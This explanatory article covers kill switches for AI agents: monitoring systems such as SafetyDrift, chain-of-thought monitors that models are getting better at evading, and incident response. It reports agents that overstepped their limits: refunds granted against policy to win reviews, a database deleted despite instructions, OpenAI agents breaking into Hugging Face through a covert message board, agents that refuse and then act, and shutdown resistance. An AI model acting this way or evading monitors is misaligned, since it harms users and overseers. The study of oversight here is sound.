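# Kill switches for AI agents: who should hold them and whether they work

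## What a kill switch for an AI agent is, and the proposal to train several people to use it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as code, browsers and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks. A kill switch is any means of stopping an agent that is already running. Companies have begun to let agents approve transactions, write code, answer customers and move data between systems, often faster than a person can follow. Some security officers and governments now want a way to shut an agent off quickly.

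The term "kill switch" comes from machinery. The red button on a lathe or at the foot of an escalator stops the machine as fast as possible, even if stopping does some damage, and is designed so that a panicked bystander can use it. What it means to turn off an AI agent depends on the agent's parts, since it has no motor to stop.

### A refund agent and its parts

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, sends $40 back to the customer's card and writes to confirm, all without anyone at the shop reading the exchange.

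The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies, describes an AI agent as a system built around a model that interprets the situation and picks actions. The system also includes tools, outside data, memory and planning routines, and its designers intend it to run without continuous human intervention. Some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task, so a kill switch may have to stop more than one agent.

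The model is the trained network that produces the agent's outputs. In the kettle case, it might output a line of text requesting a $40 payment against a certain order. That line can't move money by itself; the ordinary software that runs the model has to read it and pass the request to the payment service. Engineers often call this software a harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes it as the layer connecting the model to its instructions, its tools and the place where its code runs. The payment service accepts the request because it comes with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a program use an account or service.

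In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, illustrates the same separation with the example of an email. A model asked to send one "emits a request and nothing more", and whether it is sent depends on the program that holds the account. Perez concludes that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop it, whatever the model outputs.

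In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes how the company runs remote sessions of its office agent, Claude Cowork. The agent works in a temporary, sealed-off environment and never holds the real credentials for connected services. A separate program outside that environment adds them to each request on its way to a service. Whoever controls that program can cut off the agent's access to those services without the agent's cooperation.

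Even so, OpenAI warns in its guide that stopping the program and revoking its credential are separate operations. If the shop shuts down the refund program, a token that the program has already passed to another service may still work. Work already under way continues if the shop only revokes the token. Even a small agent therefore needs at least two switches. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and it may not control both switches, because the developer, the company that builds the model, may also run the surrounding program on its own machines.

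### Guardrails and supervision

A guardrail is a rule, filter or permission meant to prevent a harmful action before it happens. The shop might forbid refunds above $100 without a person's approval. OpenAI gives an example of why a valid credential is not enough to prevent such actions. An agent that pays invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoices are not held up. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked, and older software would have stopped because the case fell outside its rules. OpenAI proposes a guardrail that requires approval for anything beyond the assigned task.

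A kill switch is for when no guardrail caught the problem. Perez makes this point about the standard advice for agents with too much access, which is to grant the narrowest permissions possible and require approval for anything consequential. These measures are meant to prevent problems, and they don't stop a system that is already running.

Continuous supervision also differs from a kill switch. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the country's government, recommends "human-on-the-loop" supervision, in which the system runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed. Observing can reveal a reason to stop the system, but a supervisor with no control over the refund program or its credentials can't stop the payments. Perez describes a stop as narrower than oversight, because it is for when ordinary safeguards have failed, but also as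 broader, because it need not involve a person. A machine can halt itself first and alert someone afterwards.

These categories overlap. A rule that shuts the refund agent down after fifty payments in an hour counts as a kill switch because it halts a running agent, but it also resembles a guardrail because it prevents the fifty-first payment. The six cyber agencies avoid the problem by treating all of these as control points along one workflow, with approval before a decision, live monitoring and interruption during the task, and auditing and reversal after it.

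### The proposal

John Bruggeman, chief information security officer at the technology services company CBTS, argued for a kill switch in a CNBC article by Barbara Booth. According to Market Realist's *Expert warns AI's biggest issue isn't the mass layoffs* (2026), which reported on the CNBC article, Bruggeman said that a company's chief information officer should know where the switch is, and that "multiple people should know where it is if it goes sideways." His proposal requires a switch, someone who knows how to use it, and several people who know where it is.

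Many companies would have no kill switch to use. Clinton writes that when employees connect agents to company systems without telling anyone, those agents leave no activity records for the security team and generally have no off switch. Approved agents are easier to shut off. In Claude Cowork, a single setting disables the agent's connections to outside services for every user in the organisation, including those in the middle of a session, and administrators can also cut off one group or one kind of action. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, has developed a product called "Agent Kill Switch", which targets the resources that agents need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

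According to the CNBC article, a switch is wanted because the people who run these systems no longer understand them. Alfredo Hickman, security chief at the software company Obsidian Security, told CNBC that "we're fundamentally aiming at a moving target", and that even the developers do not know where the technology is going. DigitalToday, a South Korean technology news site that also covered the article, said the danger comes less from the systems' autonomy than from complexity that people cannot follow. An IBM executive described a case similar to the kettle shop example, in which a customer service agent approved refunds against company policy.

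The argument for a kill switch is roughly that if nobody can predict how an agent will go wrong, nobody can write a guardrail for every failure, so a company should keep one blunt remedy that works without a diagnosis. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person can stop an escalator without knowing anything about escalators. But whoever is supposed to use the switch can't predict how the agent will go wrong either. To see that a run of refunds is wrong, they need some idea of what the right refunds would have been. The six cyber agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and also warn that an agent's processes can outpace human monitoring.

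An example from a railway station offers a little evidence that telling people about a switch helps. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez's account of the surveillance video, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and some tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, and news of the death may have helped as much as the campaign did, but the faster response is what we would expect if Bruggeman's advice is right.

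### What the proposal leaves open

The only hard part of stopping an escalator is remembering the button. Perez uses four questions to work out what else a stop requires: what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), on what evidence (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). Bruggeman was advising a journalist, not designing a system, so the advice understandably answers few of these questions, but a company that adopts it will have to answer them all.

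The escalator is one machine with one motor, while the refund agent consists of a model, a program, one or more credentials, possibly some sub-agents, and a queue of payments already sent to the bank. According to DigitalToday, specialists cited in the CNBC article said that stopping an AI system means halting several workflows at the same time, and that closing one application is not enough. They want a switch that controls the entire network. Perez doubts that a single switch can control an agent whose parts are spread across different companies, since stopping it at one point may leave it running at another. If Perez is right, there are several switches, and the people in Bruggeman's plan need to know where all of them are.

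Someone may know where a switch is without being allowed to use it. Anyone on the escalator may press the button, but at the shop, a clerk on the night shift may see the refunds going out and know which setting would stop them, yet lack the administrator's account. Or the clerk may have the account but no permission to interrupt business. The clerk holds the switch only with both the ability and the permission to use it. Shutdown authority, the recognised right to order a stop, may rest with a manager who is asleep and could not find the setting. Perez imagines a starker case, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat, the oven has no red button, and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account or permissions.

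The people who hold the switch also need to know its trigger, the evidence or signal that is enough to justify a stop, and telling them where the switch is doesn't tell them when to use it. Clothing caught in an escalator is easy to see. One generous refund is weak evidence, and even a hundred may only mean that the factory shipped a bad batch of kettles. If the shop requires too much evidence, it risks a missed stop, a failure to halt a system that should have been halted, but if it requires too little, it will get false stops, and customers with honest claims will wait for their money. Perez describes an assistant that drifts away from its task through a series of individually reasonable steps, none of which would warrant a stop.

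Whom to train depends partly on what each person knows. The clerk knows the refund policy, an engineer can read the program's records, someone in accounts sees the totals, and the developer knows how the model tends to behave. The clerk may insist that the refunds are wrong and the engineer that the program is working as configured, and both may be right. Perez finds this kind of division throughout agentic AI, with knowledge of the risk and the harm scattered among developer, deployer and user. If a shop trains five engineers to use the kill switch and no one else, none of them would recognise a bad refund.

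### The steps of a stop

Stopping the refund agent takes several steps. A person or monitoring program has to notice that it is misbehaving, and someone with shutdown authority has to decide that the evidence is good enough. The order then has to reach someone who can operate the switch, which may mean waking the person with the administrator's account or telephoning the company that runs the surrounding program. Even then, the agent may not halt. A model may produce outputs meant to prevent or delay its own halt, which researchers call shutdown resistance, and a switch that relies on the model's cooperation is vulnerable to it.

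When the agent is halted, some customers have already received money they were not owed, others are partway through a claim, and payments may still be waiting in a queue. The shop must bring all of this to a safe state, in which the halted system and whatever depends on it cause no further harm. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state, but Perez objects that such legal requirements rarely specify what counts as one. The Digital Transformation Agency advises Australian government bodies to be able to restore the last known safe state as well as halt the agent. The shop would find it easier to restore its records than to get the money back.

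Someone needs to be responsible for deciding when to restart an agent, as well as when to stop it. OpenAI advises companies to write down, for every agent in use, who responds to an incident, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent resumes. It also advises them to hold drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one in which the agent tries to send out sensitive data. Such a drill would test much more than whether several people can find the switch.

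## Why operators may not notice that an agent has gone wrong

The danger was obvious to the riders at Davis station, but the people who run an AI agent may see only ordinary business, such as approved refunds, stock orders and sent emails. A person or a program has to notice the fault among these actions before anyone can decide to use a kill switch.

### The comprehension gap

The comprehension gap is the distance between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand of it. Hickman's remark that developers don't know where the technology is going is a slightly odd illustration, because it concerns the future of the industry. According to Market Realist, Hickman had been talking to the founder and head of a model developer, who could not say what AI would look like in two or three years. The shop's more immediate problem is that it doesn't know what its refund agent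 will do with the next odd message. The model contains no list of refund rules that a manager could read and correct. Its behaviour comes from training, and the usual way to find out what it will do in a situation is to test it. Hickman also described a "gold rush mentality" among companies afraid of falling behind, and such companies probably do little testing.

The gap weakens different guardrails in different ways. A plain rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Whoever wrote the shop's rule requiring approval for refunds above $100 was picturing one large mistake, and the rule does nothing about a thousand small ones. Adding rules helps, but companies buy agents largely to handle messages that nobody wrote a rule for, so the gap tends to be widest where the agent is most useful.

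Other guardrails are filters, which use a model or some other statistical program to estimate whether an action is harmful. Suppose the shop's filter catches 99% of improper refunds, and that its errors are independent. If the agent attempts a hundred improper refunds, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One improper kettle refund does little harm, but the same arithmetic applies to deleting a customer database. The errors probably aren't independent either, since a filter that misses one strange message will probably miss others like it.

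Some failures arise only when systems interact. The refund agent might work well by itself, and so might a separate program that sends a discount code to anyone who has complained. Together they could encourage customers to complain, and testing either program alone would not reveal this. Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, similarly blamed the real refund case on unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not on a technical defect, according to DigitalToday. Perez argues that lawmakers should treat failure as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, where trouble in one part quickly reaches the next.

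### Two failures in which nothing crashed

Noe Ramos, vice president of AI operations at the software company Agiloft, told CNBC that small errors build up over weeks or months into extra work, breaches of regulation or lost trust. Ramos calls this "silent failure at scale" and said that "because nothing crashes, it can take time before anyone realizes it's happening."

In the first, a drinks maker introduced new labels for the holidays. Its AI system failed to recognise them and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. This could happen even with every part in working order. Suppose the software counts finished cans by their labels and orders another run whenever the count is too low. If it can't match the new labels to any product, the count stays low and it keeps ordering. The real system may have worked differently, but in this example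 each order would have been correct if stock had really been low. A guardrail that checked orders one at a time would have found nothing unusual about the product or the quantity.

A forklift driver might have spotted the problem days before anyone in the office, where the switch presumably was, because the extra pallets would have taken up room in the warehouse. But the driver would have needed to know that software was placing the orders and that holiday stock wasn't meant to pile up like that.

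The refund case may have been even harder to notice, because the evidence may have looked like good news. DigitalToday reports that the agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of the same CNBC article, adds that it did so to get positive reviews. The two descriptions fit together if the company measured reviews but not compliance with the policy. If the kettle shop displayed its customer ratings on a screen and the agent started refunding everybody, the manager would see the ratings climb and conclude that the agent was doing well. The loss would appear only in the refund total in the accounts, perhaps at the end of the month.

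Both stories are anecdotes. DigitalToday names neither company, and the refund story comes from an executive at a firm that sells security software. They are decent evidence that such failures happen, but poor evidence of how often. Still, they suggest that the person best placed to notice a fault may be someone who watches the stock or the money and never looks at the agent.

### Drift

Each of the drinks maker's surplus orders rested on the same mistake. In drift, by contrast, every step is reasonable given the ones before it, and only the sequence is wrong. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a company asks to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, as the task requires. It reads customers' emails, some of which contain personal details, and saves what it finds to a working file. Then it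 emails the team through an outside service, as instructed, and includes the raw customer data. Someone reviewing these actions one at a time might well have approved them all.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "drift" for cases where a model refuses a harmful request in words but later carries out parts of it anyway. Several models did this in the paper's tests, often beginning with an innocuous step such as inspecting a file. The paper attributes this to the program around the model, which didn't treat a refusal as final and kept asking for the next step. This kind of drift is especially misleading for an operator, because anyone who read the start of the record would find a polite refusal and probably stop reading.

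### SafetyDrift: predicting a violation a few steps ahead

Dhodapkar and Pishori tried to build a monitor that tracks the whole run. It records the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used (from reading files at the low end to network access at the high end), and whether its actions can be undone. The first two records can only go up, since an agent can't unread a password. Twelve fixed rules turn the three records into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that reaches "violated" stays there, on the reasoning that actions such as sending an email can't be reversed.

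They then ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated office tasks, several times each, for a total of 357 runs. They used 285 of these runs to estimate how often an agent at one level moved to another on its next step. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each move depends only on the present level. An agent at "mild" had a 74% chance of staying there, a 13% chance of moving to "elevated" and a 13% chance of moving directly to a violation. An agent at "elevated" had a 7% chance of committing a violation on the next step. An agent at "mild" therefore has about a 24% chance of committing a violation within two steps (0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07) and a 46% chance within five.

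Strangely, the five-step risk from "critical" is lower, at about 30%, because of the mix of tasks. Agents at "mild" were mostly doing research and communication, where every run ended in a violation, while agents at "critical" were spread across all kinds of work. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain for each kind of task. The five-step risk from "mild" was 85% in communication tasks, while the risk from any level stayed under 5% in system administration and code debugging. Their monitor looks up the risk for the current task and level and intervenes when it passes a threshold, for instance by blocking the action or pausing for a person's approval.

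They tested it on the remaining 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation and 34 did not, and compared it with simpler monitors.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| A language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same, shown the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's warning came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, in runs that averaged about eight steps. The time this gives a person to respond depends on the agent's speed. Showing the language model more of the run made it more likely to judge any run unsafe, but not much better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones.

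The 94.7% is less impressive because violations in these tasks depended almost entirely on the type of work: all 100 communication runs had one, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the outset, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). That is about as good as SafetyDrift, so the experiment can't show that following the agent's steps adds much to knowing the type of task.

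The definition of a violation is also a problem. The labels are based on the tools the agent used and the sensitivity of the files it opened, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their system can't inspect the text of an email. An agent that read customer records, removed the personal details and sent a clean summary would still have been given a violation. Because the task consists of reading sensitive material and then writing to someone, an agent could hardly complete it without being given one, which may be why the rate was 100%.

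Half of the runs in this study had a violation, but violations are presumably much rarer in real use. If one run in a thousand went wrong, a monitor with SafetyDrift's rates would catch nine or ten bad runs in 10,000 and raise nearly 1,200 false alarms. If a company halted its agent at every alarm, fewer than one stop in a hundred would be justified. Dhodapkar and Pishori sensibly say that each deployer should choose the alarm threshold to suit its work, but they have no data from real workplaces to guide the choice. Apart from 19 runs with a smaller Claude model, all their evidence comes from one model in a simulated environment.

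The paper also states that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from the mathematics of any chain where each level has some path to a violation and no violation can be reversed. The probability of ending in a violation reaches 1 if the run goes on forever. Real tasks end, and Dhodapkar and Pishori advise readers to interpret the result with care.

### Monitors that read what the model writes

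Larger companies now use AI models to do much of the monitoring of their agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the typical arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One AI agent reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, which is the text the second agent uses to plan those actions. An alarm from the monitor can trigger a stop, either by activating an automatic safeguard or by alerting a person to investigate.

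The planning text is valuable because an agent can take the same action for good or bad reasons. A $40 refund looks identical in the payment record whether the agent approved it because the kettle was broken or because refunds bring good reviews. If the agent's written reasoning mentions the reviews, a monitor that reads it has grounds to raise an alarm. The planning text would have been less useful at the drinks maker, because any reasoning there would presumably have recorded that stock was low and that the factory should make more, which was a sound inference from bad data.

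*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) described models' readable reasoning as an unusual opportunity for safety, but warned that monitoring it would miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request, which made it harder for them to fake.

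By December, AISI had found that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, add that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 summarised the findings in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Models can now solve harder problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often any of this happens in ordinary use, so the evidence only covers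 what models can do when asked.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and that later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. They call these two abilities imperfect measures of how well a monitor would do, but they also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

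This is a reason not to base a trigger on written reasoning alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes that read signals inside the model, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. According to Axios, the company tells its responders to pause the agent's activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This addresses the comprehension gap, because a responder who can't work out what the agent is doing has to stop it. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, though it is easier to catch an incident in hindsight.

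Axios reports that Anthropic, as part of a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time and never caught 20, so it must have caught the other 12 in some trials but not in others. Axios gives the overall result as 50% caught, which counts any attack the monitor noticed at least once in ten tries. A real attack may allow only one try, and on these figures the monitor would then catch somewhere between 23% and 47%. Attacks designed to test a monitor are presumably harder to spot than a generous refund agent, so the shop might do better, but nobody has measured it.

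Whether a monitor works also depends on where a company installs it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that AI monitors have become the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. They want independent evaluators to work inside the companies and check, among other things, that monitors cover every setting in which agents run, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that they deserve trust. A shop that rents its agent from a developer would struggle to check any of this.

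### Limits that need no understanding of the model

Plenty of guardrails work without anyone understanding the model, so a company still has reason to invest in them as well as in a kill switch. If the shop's payment service caps refunds at $2,000 a day, the agent can't give away more than that, whatever its reasons. If the drinks maker had capped production at some multiple of confirmed orders, it would probably have had far fewer spare cans.

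*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* supports this reply. It describes the agents that refused and then acted anyway as planners without "enforced invariants", which are conditions that the surrounding program maintains whatever the model outputs. Without them, an agent can drift into forbidden actions even when its first decision was correct. Spending limits and missing permissions are both invariants of this kind. An agent with no credential for the customer database can't leak the database, so nobody has to predict whether it would try.

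Someone who understands the business still has to choose the limit. Suppose the shop's legitimate refunds come to $800 on a normal day. With a limit of $2,000, the agent can wrongly refund another $1,200 a day, or $36,000 a month, without reaching it. With a limit of $900, the first bad batch of kettles leaves customers waiting for money the shop owes them. The shop has to make the usual trade between missed stops and false stops, but it can do so in advance, using last year's accounts, which is better than deciding during an incident.

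Limits on quantity also miss actions of the wrong kind. The agent in OpenAI's example that tried to renew a lapsing subscription was within its budget and dealing with an approved vendor. A stricter rule can catch some of these cases. To guard against drift, a company could forbid any agent that has read sensitive records from writing to anyone outside, which requires no prediction. But under that rule, all of Dhodapkar and Pishori's communication runs would have ended in a refusal, with no summary sent, even if the agent had properly cleaned the data first.

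*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) objects to relying on restrictions for a different reason, arguing that developers can't contain behaviour they can't detect. After agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, developers quickly locked their systems down, but their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace. AISI, which understands these models as well as almost any organisation, seems to agree that restrictions need monitoring alongside them. During one of its cyber security tests, agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what it changed before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them.

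Guardrails can still work despite the comprehension gap. The gap does most damage to guardrails that have to recognise a bad action, and much less to those that only count or forbid actions. Limits on the number of actions also help operators notice a problem, because an agent that hits a limit triggers an event they can see. If the payment service rejects the fifty-first $40 refund of the day, the night clerk can investigate, and doesn't need to understand the model to think that fifty refunds for broken kettles is a lot.

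## Whether people can decide in time

After the night clerk notices the fifty-first refund, someone still has to decide whether to stop the agent, and it keeps working in the meantime. The number of actions it takes before it halts is roughly:

actions before the halt = agent's rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and a manager spends 30 minutes reviewing an alarm. The agent takes 20 × 30 = 600 more actions during the review. If the alarm took 10 minutes to arrive and the stop takes 2 minutes to reach every program and credential, the total is 20 × 42 = 840 actions. Requiring several people to agree makes the decision slower still.

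The refund agent is much slower than that. At fifty refunds a day, it pays out about one every half hour, so a 30-minute review costs the shop around $40. People have plenty of time to decide, and nearly all the loss builds up before anyone notices. Even a serious attack can be fairly slow. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That averages fewer than three actions a minute across all of OpenAI's agents, though they presumably worked in bursts.

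ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields and found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Norton (2026), in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have*, adds that only 12% reported regularly testing shutdown or override procedures, so some of the time estimates were probably guesses.

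The formula also has a limitation, which is that it counts every action equally. Sometimes one action does nearly all the damage.

### A deletion that took nine seconds

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane wrote that it took 9 seconds for the agent to wipe both the database and the backups stored with it, using a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

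Nobody could have noticed, decided and acted in that time. Halting the agent a second after it sent the request probably wouldn't have stopped the deletion anyway, because Railway's machines were already carrying it out.

The story has nonetheless been used to advertise kill switches. In *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Bill McDermott, head of the software company ServiceNow, told it to 25,000 people in Las Vegas while presenting a product that can stop any agent in one action. (The article calls the company in the story "Rabbit OS".) A colleague then demonstrated the switch on a simulated agent that had received a hidden instruction to set shipping prices to $1. The demonstration suits a kill switch much better than the story does, because underpriced orders arrive one after another and stopping the agent after the first ten prevents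 the rest.

According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, PocketOS recovered its data because its hosting company kept disaster backups on different storage. The company restored the data in about an hour and repaired the weak point that had let the request through. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) nevertheless records a 30-hour outage. SecureWorld also notes that the agent had a written instruction not to do what it did.

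A company can also give people more time by delaying dangerous actions. If a host waited a day before carrying out any deletion, its customers would have a day to cancel it, however fast the agent acted. This works for deletions and large payments, which can usually wait, but not for an agent whose job is to respond quickly.

### Why people with a working switch do not use it

So far the formula has assumed that whoever decides will choose to stop. None of the riders who passed Steven McCluskey at Davis station pressed the stop button, though two pulled at him briefly before moving on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, which suggests that indifference isn't the explanation. Perhaps nobody thought of the button. In the July accident, the rider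 just ahead pressed it, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026).

Airline pilots are a better test of the proposal to train people, because they are trained to stop and their employers require them to. An approach to a runway is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is, for example, too fast or descending too steeply. The pilots should then "go around", which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. It also cites a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway, which found that going around would have prevented 83% of those accidents.

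To find out why, their project surveyed 2,340 pilots. It randomly assigned those who had done both to describe either a go-around or an unstable approach they had continued. Asked how risky or unmanageable the instability was, pilots who went around gave an average rating of 4.20 on a six-point scale, against 2.36 for those who continued. The two groups were almost equally confident that they could fly a go-around. Pilots describing a go-around were also about four times as likely to recall someone prompting the crew to make one (56% against 13%). Memory may account for part of this, since a pilot who landed safely has reason to remember the approach as manageable, but the results suggest that the pilots who continued mostly didn't see a danger that called for stopping the approach.

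Formal punishment does little to explain why pilots continue an approach instead of going around. Among the pilots randomly assigned to describe a continued approach, 45% said their company reprimanded pilots for such approaches, and only 4% said it did so for go-arounds. But they reported slightly more pressure from colleagues and schedules than the pilots who went around. A couple of airlines told the project that their compliance was close to 100%, so trained people can evidently do better than 3%.

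More training, the usual response to such failures, may not be enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that advise judges on bail, and concluded that people can't reliably do the job. One reason is automation bias, a tendency to defer to an automated system and check it less carefully. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the system gave no warning. Police in London, for instance, believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Studies have found that automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

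People also make mistakes by overruling algorithms. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, usually with worse results. Noticing that an agent has gone badly wrong may be easier than predicting whether a particular defendant will reoffend. But the night clerk still has to judge whether the agent's refunds are right, and Green found that people make this kind of judgement badly. Green wants government agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The shop could test its own oversight cheaply by having the agent approve some bad refunds during an unannounced drill and seeing whether anyone stops it.

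Perez points out that attention also fades when a person monitors a process that rarely requires action, as the holder of a kill switch does on most shifts. Frequent false alarms are hardly better, because at the rates worked out earlier for SafetyDrift, the holder would see more than a hundred for every real alarm and might well start dismissing alarms without reading them.

The clerk also has personal reasons to wait. If the clerk halts the agent on a busy Saturday and the refunds turn out to be correct, everyone will know who stopped it. If the clerk does nothing and the refunds turn out to be wrong, the loss will look like the agent's fault. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs legal blame for a system without really controlling it. Green warns that oversight rules can shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. In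 the ISACA poll, 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

The company as a whole may be just as reluctant. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, said in an interview for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because shutting down a system hurts a company's operations and competitive position. Those losses are immediate, while the harm avoided is uncertain and may fall on somebody else.

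OpenAI's experience gives an idea of how much a pause can disrupt a company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports on the pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in, and in late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI accepted this disruption, which counts somewhat against Vermeer, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

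### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Before the break-in, OpenAI lost weeks to poor communication. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the company resumed its tests. On July 19, it began stopping the runs involved. A kill switch would not have helped in those weeks, because the evidence hadn't reached the people who could have ordered a stop.

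OpenAI has since set time limits. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity reaching the monitoring system. A suspected violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

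If both steps take their full time, an agent taking 20 actions a minute completes 1,200 before anyone pauses it, or about 160 at the average rate of the Hugging Face break-in. An hour is far better than eight weeks, but still slow compared with the agents. During the break-in, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. Faster detection also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the extra computing for the new monitoring at roughly 20%.

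The rule tells responders to pause the agent when they are unsure, so a responder who pauses a harmless run has followed instructions and should be less afraid of blame. But Vermeer's point about incentives still applies, because anyone who wants an expensive run to continue now has a reason to call the alert a false alarm.

The rule also relies on somebody answering the page. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested a stricter arrangement to Hall, in which a chip runs only while it receives a fresh signal every minute. If the signal stopped, the chip would stop too, whereas at OpenAI a person still has to pause the system. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, confirms that the process depends on people for now. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with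 milder responses for lesser ones.

### Stopping or continuing by default

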